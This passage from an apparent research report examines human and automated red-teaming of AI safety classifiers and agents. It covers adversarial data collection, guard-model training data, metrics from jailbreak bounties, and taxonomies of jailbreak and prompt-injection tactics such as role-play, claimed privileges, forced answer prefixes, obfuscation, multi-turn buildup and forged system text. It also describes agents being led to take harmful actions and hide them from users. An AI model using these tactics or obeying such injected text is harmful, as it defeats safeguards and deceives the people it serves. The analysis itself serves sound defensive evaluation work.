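- With a fixed model, workers saw a model's answer to each statement and earned a bonus if they fooled it. The model stayed the same for all 20 rounds.
- With an updated model, workers earned the same bonus, but the researchers retrained the model after every round on all the data so far.

To check the labels, at least three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's answer, and two more did so if they disagreed. The researchers kept a statement only if all three, or four of the five, gave the same label. Each collection ended up with between 6,900 and 7,700 statements, including those that hadn't fooled the model. One round took about a day.

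The researchers then trained models on each collection and tested them on about 1,000 statements that experts had written without trying to fool a model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the updated-model data was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. That model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the no-model data, which implies that the no-model version was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on the fixed-model data scored between the two.

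The researchers also trained a newer model, ALBERT, on each collection to check whether the data helped only the model that workers were attacking. ALBERT's accuracy before this training was 69.1%.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALBERT's accuracy after training | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Similarity of each statement to its closest match | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
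| Accuracy of a model that sees only the statement | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

The order stayed the same, but the advantage shrank. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with the updated-model data than with the no-model data, so part of the original benefit was probably specific to the model under attack.

The similarity scores fit Redwood's experience. Statements written against a fixed model resembled one another slightly more than those written with no model, while statements written against an updated model were the most varied. The difference is small, but it is consistent with workers reusing a trick for as long as it works.

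The accuracy of a model given only the statement measures how much the style reveals the answer. Such a model can't check whether the statement follows from the paragraph, so it can do much better than chance only by using the wording. The wording revealed less in both kinds of adversarial data than in the ordinary data, so adversarial collection doesn't always make the style problem worse. In this project, workers wrote examples with both answers, and the final collections were roughly balanced between them.

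The model trained on ordinary data did best for the first four rounds, or about 2,200 statements. Adversarial data was better only after that, and each adversarial statement cost about twice as much. A developer with a small budget and a new classifier may therefore do better to start with ordinary labelled examples and pay for attacks once the gains from ordinary data level off, as they did here.

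These results may overstate how well the method would work for safety. The workers wrote about 700 training statements for each of ten paragraphs, which covered a small space densely, and the space of harmful requests is far larger. On two established tests with other passages, the models trained on the three collections did about equally well, and no better than the starting model. Twenty rounds had improved the updated model on those ten paragraphs without making it noticeably better at language inference in general.

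### Human and synthetic training data

By 2025, Anthropic was training classifiers largely on synthetic data, meaning text written by language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a list of rules, or constitution, that describes forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with buying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of school chemistry. They then have a model that Anthropic hadn't trained to refuse write prompts and replies in every category. They translate and paraphrase this text and apply known jailbreak methods to it. They also give a model descriptions of these methods and ask it to invent new attacks.

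When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples, which is much faster than commissioning another round of attacks. Classifiers trained on more of these examples, and on more kinds of rewording, were generally more robust, although larger attack sets have sometimes given weaker defences elsewhere.

In this project, contractors instead supplied harmless text for the training data, so that Anthropic didn't have to use its customers' conversations. The company's attackers mainly tested the finished classifiers, but what they found still affected the design. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also trained on synthetic data. Its first classifier used little compute, screened every exchange, and passed suspicious ones to a better classifier. Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold so that it would flag the vast majority of the examples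 from the company's internal red teaming.

Some attacks on the older system succeeded because its classifiers read prompts and replies separately, and each looked harmless without the other. Anthropic responded by having the prompt classifier read the reply as well, with no special training for this. More examples of such attacks might not have helped much, because a classifier can't learn to use information it never receives. Before adding a batch of attacks to the training data, a developer should therefore check whether a person could spot the harm from the classifier's input alone.

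*HaloGuard 1.0* uses the synthetic approach on a larger scale. Astroware's training, validation and test data together contain about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are everyday requests. On seven public tests, the smaller of Astroware's two models had an average F1 of 90.9, with a false negative rate of 9.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%. The larger model had an average F1 of 92.0. Even the smaller model scored higher than every other open guard model the company tested, including some over 30 times its size.

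Astroware still based the style of each generated prompt on a human-written one. It says that synthetic prompts tend to be too clean and explicit, and that a classifier trained on them learns the marks of machine writing instead of the safety policy. Some of the human-written prompts came from the training portions of public test datasets, so the test prompts probably resemble the training data more than a new attacker's messages would. The scores may therefore be somewhat too high, for the reason Fomin identified.

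### What happens without the human-written part

A few teams have removed one part of their training data at a time and retrained. Choi and colleagues at KAIST and KakaoBank did this for ExpGuard, a guard model for finance, medicine and law. Its training set had 27,887 human-written items from existing safety datasets, 8,859 from real users' conversations with chatbots, and 19,907 synthetic items on the three specialist fields. The table gives F1 for harmful prompts.

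| Training data | Six public tests, average | ExpGuard's own specialist test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 85.7 | 93.3 |
| Without human-written items | 81.3 | 93.4 |
| Without real users' conversations | 84.1 | 93.2 |
| Without synthetic specialist items | 85.1 | 85.3 |

Removing the human-written items also lowered the average F1 for harmful replies on public tests from 78.5 to 73.9. So human-written data helped with general harms, while synthetic data helped with questions that only someone who knows the field would recognize as dangerous. Hiring specialists to write nearly 20,000 such questions would have been expensive.

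The comparison exaggerates the difference between human-written and synthetic data, though. The human-written items were almost half of the training set, and there is no sign that the researchers replaced them, so removing them also left the classifier with much less training data. The tests also favour training data from related sources. Aegis 2.0, one of the human-written datasets, also supplies one of the public tests, and the specialist test came from the same process as the synthetic training items. Removing either kind of data hurt performance most on the tests related to it.

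*WildGuard* (2024) found the same pattern in an older guard model. Removing the data written by human annotators lowered F1 by 1.3 to 6 points on public tests. Removing real users' conversations lowered the score by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test made up of such conversations, and removing adversarial prompts lowered it by more than 8.4 points on WildGuard's own adversarial test. By contrast, *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) trained versions of a guard for AI agents on each of two data sources and on both together, and the versions differed by only one or two points on tests built for the project.

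None of this directly measures the value of paying contractors to attack a current classifier. The human-written data in ExpGuard came from older collections, including the conversations that Bai and colleagues gathered in 2022, and nobody wrote it to beat ExpGuard. In a separate experiment, Choi and colleagues added 270 targeted specialist jailbreaks, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained the model. It then resisted jailbreaks better than every other model they tested. But a program, not a person, wrote these jailbreaks, and the same program wrote some of the attacks in the test.

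Synthetic attacks can also be harder to catch than human ones. *NodeSyn* (2026) describes a system for generating structured test questions on sensitive subjects. One guard model labeled 13.69% of a set of human-written questions about self-harm as safe, but 56.35% of NodeSyn's. Those figures compare only two particular sets of questions, and they don't show how well people would have done if they could see the guard's scores and rewrite their questions until one got through.

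A developer needs to compare how well contractor and synthetic attacks train a classifier before deciding how many attacks to buy. It could train one classifier on a few thousand contractor attacks and another on the same number of synthetic ones, using the same harmless data and threshold rule for both. New contractors who had written none of the training attacks could then try to break each classifier without knowing which one they were attacking.

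## Testing a classifier with human attackers

When new attackers test a retrained classifier, the developer has to summarize thousands of attempts in a few metrics. Any of the usual metrics can make a weak classifier look strong. They are attack success rate, time to first success, failures per thousand queries, and the quality of the answers attackers obtain compared with an unguarded model's.

### What each measure hides

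Attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers include. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes several kinds of automated attack on Anthropic's models. A tree search, which tries many prompts and develops the most promising, succeeded in 8.52% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 8.75% on Fable 5.1, so the two models look about equally resistant. But a single persuasive message, with no retries, succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The researchers also counted attempts rather than harmful goals, so a goal disguised in five ways counted five times.

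The attack success rate also depends on who is attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which over 500 people tried to write prompt injections that AI agents would obey. On one task, 9.3% of submissions worked against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% worked when the agent was protected by PromptGuard, a small classifier that screens for injections. The classifier is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the people who faced it were probably more skilled or had more practice.

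The success rate may be low only because the attacks requested little harmful information. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the prompts from a bounty on Anthropic's classifiers. Only about 16% succeeded against a model that Anthropic hadn't trained to refuse, probably because participants had reworded the questions to get past the classifiers. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to 14%, and adding classifiers for prompts and replies lowered it to 0.5%. Without the 16% figure, a reader might assume that the safeguards had stopped 99.5% of dangerous requests.

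Errors by automated judges distort the rate too. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the judges agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 attempts but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

The success rate per attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. The Decoder, a news site, reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

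Time to first success measures effort, which attack success rate does not. However, the fastest time depends on how many people are trying. If 200 people attack a classifier instead of 20, somebody will probably break it sooner, even though the classifier is no weaker. An average over successful attacks also leaves out the time spent by people who gave up, and attackers often estimate their own hours.

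Failures per thousand queries can be compared between tests of different sizes, but the measure treats every query as the same amount of effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that participants in the bounty on Anthropic's latest system sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. Many of these must have been small variations or the output of scripts. If participants doubled the total by adding idle queries, the failure rate would halve. Anthropic may have encouraged idle queries when it stopped giving participants a limited amount of API credit and let them send queries for free.

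Measuring answer quality helps exclude replies that would be useless to an attacker. To write their rubrics, Sharma and colleagues collected answers from a model without safeguards and listed the points those answers usually contained. A language model then counted how many of these points appeared in the answer an attacker obtained. If the unguarded answers scored 12 on average, an answer that scored 6 had half the detail.

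The score doesn't show which half of the answer is missing, and that half may include the step that makes the rest usable. Attackers can also exploit the grading. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, the best reports mostly did this, either by rewording the question until it looked harmless or by getting replies so long that they covered many points. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less helpful than their scores suggest.

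Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* applied two attacks, which split up the request and disguise the reply, to harmless but difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which examines 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, concludes that frontier models remain capable when jailbroken. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a successful jailbreak will produce poor answers.

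### Scale AI's 2024 experiment

In 2024, researchers mostly tested defences with automated attacks that sent a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) tested whether defences that resisted those attacks would also resist human attackers in a normal conversation. Most of the paper's researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplied the attackers. The defences were modifications to a small language model, Llama 3 8B, rather than separate classifiers.

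The attackers worked through 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set. For each one, the procedure was:

1. An attacker had up to 30 minutes to get the model to carry out the behaviour, and then rated the attack as failed, partly successful or fully successful.
2. If the attack was only partly successful, a second attacker started from scratch with another 30 minutes.
3. A reviewer checked any attack that its writer had rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third attacker tried and a second reviewer checked the result.
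4. GPT-4o checked the attacks that reviewers had approved and removed any that it considered harmless.

The researchers also ran six automated attacks. The table counts a behaviour as broken by the automated attacks if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Broken by people | Broken by automated attacks | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR | Disrupts the model's internal activity when it turns harmful | 51.7% | 8.3% | 43.4 |
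| LAT | Trains the model to withstand tampering with its internal activity | 75.4% | 10.0% | 65.4 |
| DERTA | Trains the model to refuse even partway through a reply | 87.9% | 68.3% | 19.6 |
| CYGNET | Closed system that cuts off harmful replies | 70.4% | 0%, in its developers' own tests | Not comparable |

The automated results were also a poor guide to which defence people would find hardest to break. People broke CYGNET more often than RR, even though CYGNET had resisted every comparable automated attack in its developers' tests and RR hadn't resisted all of them in this study.

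The average length of successful attacks also gave a misleading ranking, making RR look easier to break than LAT because it left out the time spent on failures. Successful attacks took 13.9 minutes on average against RR and 17.3 minutes against LAT, but attackers failed on nearly half of the behaviours with RR and only a quarter with LAT. If each failure took a single 30-minute session, the attackers spent about 42 minutes per success on RR and 27 on LAT.

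Li and colleagues warn against reading the experiment as proof that people are better attackers than automated methods. People could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one message, while every automated attack had to work in one. People could also adjust how random the model's replies were, but two of the automated methods could use the model's internal workings, which people couldn't see. People worked under a time limit, while the programs had a limit on computing steps. Human attacks cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might have given a different result.

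The group of attackers also changed during the project, and their skill varied. The checks differed too, though this probably put the human attackers at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the attacks that reviewers had approved.

General skill at jailbreaking was less useful on a specialist subject. In a separate test, attackers tried to recover biology knowledge that researchers had tried to remove from a model. The attackers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed in 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and stopped the test after 240 hours in total. The attackers succeeded less often than against any of the four HarmBench defences, but their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

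### Human and automated attackers in 2026

Automated attackers have since improved a great deal. Nasr and colleagues used a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising prompt injections after seeing how the target responded. They tested it on four classifiers that screen for injections and gave it each classifier's score as feedback. The program succeeded in over 90% of cases against three classifiers and in 71% against the fourth.

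People still did better on the 29 scenarios that both faced. At least one person broke each scenario, while the program broke 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. But this compares many people with one run of the program, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped the program considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the program beat the other two.

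By July 2026 OpenAI had reported the opposite result. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack by playing against other models that OpenAI was training to resist it. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and human red teamers the same prompt injection scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and had them attack GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and people on 13%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give either side's time or number of attempts, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in effort. GPT-Red was also trained extensively, with as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest projects of that kind.

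Even so, OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red teamers. The September 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues suggests why it makes sense to use both. Their seven specialists broke 20 of 42 banking scenarios on GPT-5.4 mini. When the researchers added the attacks that two automated methods had found, the total rose to 35. On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the automated attacks broke nothing that the specialists hadn't already broken, but the programs had never trained or searched against those two models. (The paper says that the combined results cover 45 scenarios, but the percentages for these models only fit 42.)

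These three comparisons all involve prompt injection, where software can check whether an agent sent money or deleted a file. It's harder for software to check whether a reply would help someone make a weapon, and a program that learns from a flawed score may learn to exploit the flaw. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which proved nothing about the defence. People may therefore keep an advantage over automated attackers for longer against classifiers that block harmful information.

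### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For a 2025 bounty, Sharma and colleagues chose 405 people from 800 applicants through HackerOne, a bug bounty company. They estimate that 183 participants were active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers.

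Participants looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to all ten of Anthropic's test questions. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered. For most of the programme, they could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They divided the usage logs into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person was active, and adjusted the total using the hours participants reported in surveys. Self-reports may be too high, and the paper's headline figure is a more conservative "over 3,000" hours. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. That is far less than the $139 an hour that Zhang and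 colleagues' specialists cost, because Anthropic paid mainly for results rather than time.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

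One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak, but this was due to a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged a reply. Attackers can exploit such bugs no matter how accurate the classifier is, so a developer should have people attack the whole system as users will encounter it.

The main weakness of the 2025 result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Bounty participants never had a chance to attack this version, but together with the model's own safeguards, it blocked over 95% of a set of attacks that differed from its training examples, compared with 14% for the model alone.

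*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, reports tests of four systems that refused far fewer ordinary requests. The tests now used eight questions, and Anthropic counted an attack as a serious failure if it got the system to answer more than five in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
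| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, which also uses the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

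Against the older design, participants found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail, after 27 hours of work on average. They found only one such attack against the combined classifier, after 100 hours.

In the bounty on the third system, no attack drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on all eight questions. But according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. So a universal jailbreak may still exist even if the participants in a bounty didn't find one with the time, tools and rewards they had.

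In 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no participant found one that drew out at least half of an unguarded model's detail on all eight questions. This result doesn't rule out fairly frequent failures. If participants found such an attack every 580 hours on average, and discoveries came at random, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. The estimate applies only to attackers like those in the bounty, and a better-equipped group could find one much faster.

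### Could the improvement be luck?

The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the combined classifier had 2 in 226,000, which is less than half the rate. With so few failures, the difference could easily be luck.

Suppose the two systems were equally weak. The newer design received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. Each of the 15 failures would then have a 24.5% chance of falling to the newer design, which would get 3.7 on average. The chance that it gets exactly k failures is:

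P(k) = C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k failures out of 15.

| Failures on the newer design | Probability if the systems are equally weak |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 16.3% |
| 2 or fewer | 24.9% |

Two equally weak systems would therefore produce a result at least this good for the newer design about 25% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%. The result also doesn't show that the systems are equal, since a newer design that was several times stronger could have produced it.

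The three newer systems combined give stronger evidence, with 8 failures in 993,000 queries and a probability of about 4.5% by the same calculation. But Anthropic changed the rules before testing the last two. It replaced four of the questions, gave participants sample questions and rubrics, and paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. Some of these changes would help attackers and others would lower the count of failures, so the combined figure reflects differences between the bounties as well as between the classifiers.

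A much larger test could settle the question, but it would be expensive. Anthropic would need roughly 50 failures in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference at the 5% significance level. At the rates it observed, that would take about 1.8 million queries to each system.

All of these calculations assume that queries are independent, each with the same small chance of causing a serious failure. This is doubtful because a participant may spend hundreds of queries refining one idea and then use it in several reports. Suppose the 15 failures came from only six separate discoveries, five on the older design and one on the newer. Two equally weak systems would produce a split at least that favourable to the newer design about 54% of the time. The 25% figure therefore probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

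The systems also protected different models and faced different campaigns, so one may have attracted better attackers. A developer could avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning attackers to systems, as Ganguli and colleagues did, and comparing the share of attackers who break each system. This would require many skilled attackers, but a person who made many discoveries would count only once.

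### Turning human attacks into fixed test sets

Bringing in new attackers for every small change to a classifier would be too expensive, so developers also save old attacks and replay them. To compare designs for its final system, Anthropic used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red teaming, all from people whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. But for each pair of classifiers it combined, Anthropic chose the weighting that scored best on those same exchanges, so the reported scores are slightly too good.

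Replaying attacks is useful outside a single company only if attacks written for one model also work on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a test set that relies on attacks carrying over in this way. The benchmark came from a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by leaking private data or making forbidden purchases. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

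The researchers filtered the successes with a stricter automated judge, then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of behaviour and model. With 44 behaviours and 22 models, this allowed at most 4,840 attacks, and the final set has 4,700. The limit of five prevents the easiest targets and most popular tricks from dominating the set, as they would in a random sample of the 62,000 successes.

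They then replayed the attacks against 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. With one query per behaviour, the attacks worked on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, they worked on nearly all behaviours for most models. One of the contest's organisers said in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred, depending on the model.

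Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to transfer best. A developer paying for a reusable test set should therefore have its contractors attack the most robust system available, even though fewer attacks will succeed. Models that weren't in the contest may still look more robust than they are, because none of the attacks were written against them.

Test sets like this become less useful over time because developers train on the attacks in them, or on similar ones. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of prompt injection that worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. After OpenAI had used its automated attackers in training, its success rate was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's latest model also resists over 97% of the attacks in several of the company's other prompt injection tests, so those tests are now too easy to be informative.

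Attackers, meanwhile, switch to new attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injections. Fixed attacks from a public benchmark succeeded 2% of the time, but the automated search, which could adapt its attacks to the model, succeeded 96% of the time. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that security tests must keep changing for this reason, and recommends contests with human attackers to measure how defences perform against people who adapt.

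Gray Swan planned to keep its benchmark private and add attacks from later contests. Privacy makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but also for outsiders to check whether the attacks and the judging are sound. Frequent updates mean that scores from different years aren't comparable, so a developer can run its old classifier on the new attacks too. It can then compare the old and new classifiers on the same attacks, and a sharp drop in the old classifier's score shows that the new attacks are harder.

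## Tactics that recur in the collected attacks

Attackers who want different things often use the same method, or tactic. One person hides a request for malware in a short story, and another hides a request for a racist joke the same way. A developer needs to record both the tactic and the harm requested to tell what training data a classifier lacks. A classifier that misses requests about explosives however people phrase them needs more data about explosives, while one that misses requests on any subject once they are part of a short story needs more stories in its training data.

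Few collections are large enough to separate the two well. The 1,849 cybersecurity prompts that Oathout and colleagues used in September 2026 cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics. That makes 160 combinations, with fewer than 12 prompts each on average.

### Three lists of tactics

Scale AI's 2024 list, by Li and colleagues, grew out of dozens of commercial red-teaming projects. It describes seven tactics, four of them with subtypes, and Li and colleagues had attackers label each successful attack with its main tactic. Giarrusso and colleagues, at Sapienza University of Rome, started from categories in earlier research and refined them using attacks they had collected from students. They also ended up with seven groups, which they call families, but they gave each conversation as many labels as it needed. Surge AI described only two strategies that got violent passages past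 Redwood's classifier: implication and figurative language.

The matches in this table are approximate, because each list divides the tactics differently.

| What the attacker does | Scale | Sapienza | Surge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks plainly | Direct request | Counted as "no technique" | – |
| Sets the request in fiction, a role or an innocent purpose | Request framing | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | – |
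| Uses emotion, urgency or authority | Request framing | Persuasion | – |
| Claims that the rules are off or that the user has special permission | Injection | Privilege escalation | – |
| Dictates the answer's wording or form so that a refusal doesn't fit | Injection, output format | Goal conflict | – |
| Supplies harmful text and asks the model to confirm or extend it | Echoing | Goal conflict | – |
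| Disguises the wording | Obfuscation | Encoding and obfuscation | Figurative language |
| Buries the request in other material | Obfuscation | Cognitive overload | – |
| Builds up to the request over several messages | Hidden intention streamline | Data poisoning | – |
| Leaves the reader to infer the harm | No close match | No close match | Implication |

Giarrusso and colleagues use "data poisoning" to mean tampering with the conversation, though the term usually means tampering with a model's training data. An attacker might make each message slightly more harmful than the last, plant a false fact, or fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which the model complies.

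The choice of tactic list affects which tactic looks most common. Scale's "request framing" includes fiction, role-play, urgency and emotional appeals, which the Sapienza list splits between two families. Scale also counts a plain request as a tactic, while the Sapienza data counts it as using no tactic. Scale found that plain requests were among the tactics that worked on all four defences its attackers faced.

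Surge's column is nearly empty because its writers were attacking a classifier rather than a chatbot. A chatbot follows instructions, so an attacker can try to persuade it, give it a role or claim special permission. Redwood's classifier only scored passages of fiction for violence, so a writer would have gained little by telling it that the rules were off. The writers instead had to hide the violence from the classifier while keeping it clear to a human reader.

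Surge's writers used implication by stating that someone would be hurt unless a certain thing happened, and then that it hadn't happened, without describing the injury. They also used figurative language, describing the injury in poetic terms that the classifier didn't associate with violence. Euphemisms and metaphors would both count as obfuscation on the other two lists, but euphemisms had failed and metaphors worked, so knowing an attack's category doesn't tell a developer whether its classifier will catch it.

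### What the students tried

The Sapienza attacks came from 48 students on a master's course, who each had a two-hour session. They attacked Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on Italian and English text. The students had nine tasks, including drawing out gender bias, getting instructions that could cause physical harm, and making the model reveal a hidden word. They held 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled the tactics by hand.

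| Family | Conversations | Share of all conversations | Success rate per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
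| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Ready-made triggers from earlier research | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because students often combined tactics. A role-play that became gradually more harmful would count under both impersonation and data poisoning, so the rates don't isolate the effect of either.

Chance could also account for much of the ranking. Data poisoning succeeded in 34 of 198 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 23%. The 15.1% success rate for impersonation is well within that range. The gap between data poisoning and encoding is larger, but these are the most and least successful of the seven families, and some gap between the extremes would appear even if all seven worked equally well.

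The students also attacked only one small model, which might not have understood some of the encoded requests. If so, encoding would look less effective here than it would against a more capable model.

### Why the commonest tactic need not be the most effective

Half of the Sapienza conversations used role-play or another fictional or innocent setting, but three other rows in the table have similar or higher success rates. People choose a tactic before they know whether it will work, and role-play is easy to think of, needs no technical skill and suits almost any request. Of the 48 students, 36 used the subtype that gives the request an innocent purpose, such as research. It was the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks. An attacker may reasonably prefer a tactic that is worth trying on any task to one that works better on a few.

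Keeping only successful attacks makes popular tactics look more effective than they are. Impersonation appears in 105 of the 185 Sapienza successes, or 57%. A developer who saw only those 185 conversations might conclude that its model was especially weak against impersonation, when the tactic's success rate was only slightly above average.

Success rates can mislead too, because some tasks are easier than others. The students succeeded in 48% of their attempts to get the model to break arbitrary restrictions in its instructions. Suppose two equally good tactics each succeed in 48% of attempts at that task and 8% of attempts at everything else. If students use the easy task for 20 of 100 attempts with one tactic and only 5 of 100 with the other, the overall rates will be 16% and 10%. That six-point difference equals most of the gap between the best and worst families in the table. Giarrusso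 and colleagues found that the easy task distorted their results, and left it out when they compared combinations of tactics.

Techniques within the same broad family can also differ in how often they succeed. Goal conflict has a below-average success rate of 11.9%, but one of its techniques, requiring the model to begin its answer with a particular phrase, succeeded 31.1% of the time. A developer that skipped the family because of its average would miss one of the strongest techniques in the data.

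Popular tactics may also stop working sooner, because developers see them first and train against them. Several of the attackers who worked for Li and colleagues said that fiction, normally one of their most reliable tactics, worked poorly on some of the four defences. One attacker relied heavily on a scenario in which everything means its opposite, and wrote of one defence, "I use that trick anywhere I can", but found it almost useless against another and had to find a replacement.

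### Attacks that take several messages

About 92% of the successful attacks on Scale's main test set took more than one message, as did 86% of those in its separate biology test. The published collection has 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of about 5.4 per conversation.

These figures don't show that the attacks needed several messages. Scale didn't limit the number of messages, so an attacker who got a refusal had good reason to reword the request and try again. If the new wording succeeded, the attack counted as a multi-message success even if that wording would have worked alone. Li and colleagues suggest checking this by either restricting attackers to one message or condensing their successful conversations into single prompts and seeing which still work.

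Some tactics depend on using several messages. In what Scale calls a hidden intention streamline, each message looks harmless and the harm appears only when they are read together. A classifier that reads one message at a time can't catch this. Other attackers used early messages to get around RR, a defence that often produced gibberish when certain words came up. They first asked ordinary questions to find out which words caused it, then established substitutes for those words in the conversation and used them in the real request.

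In the Sapienza data, conversation length made little difference to whether an attack succeeded. Successful conversations averaged 3.02 messages, compared with 2.85 for all conversations. However, the students had only two hours for all their attacks, while Scale's attackers had up to 30 minutes for each.

### The prompt injection contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* has much more data on which tactics attackers reuse. It describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan first held the contest in late 2025 and had repeated it five times by August 2026.

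Entrants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or shopping software in 18 of them, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in 8. In each scenario, the agent was carrying out an ordinary task, and the entrant controlled part of one document, message or web page that the agent read. Entrants had an easier job than a real attacker because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for.

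In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates leave out many harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the other conditions.

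To sort the attacks by strategy, the organisers had a language model describe the strategies in each submission, which produced over 150,000 descriptions. They grouped these by similarity into nearly 1,000 clusters, had another model condense the clusters, and settled on a final list of 27 by hand. The strategies fall roughly into four groups:

- **Forgery.** The attacker imitates text that the agent would normally trust, such as system instructions, earlier messages, software output or the agent's own reasoning.
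- **Persuasion.** The attacker gives a reason to comply, such as an emergency, an order from someone in authority or a supposed technical need.
- **Disguise.** The attacker hides the instruction in ordinary content, another language or an encoding.
- **Control of the reply.** The attacker tells the agent to act silently or dictates what it should tell the user.

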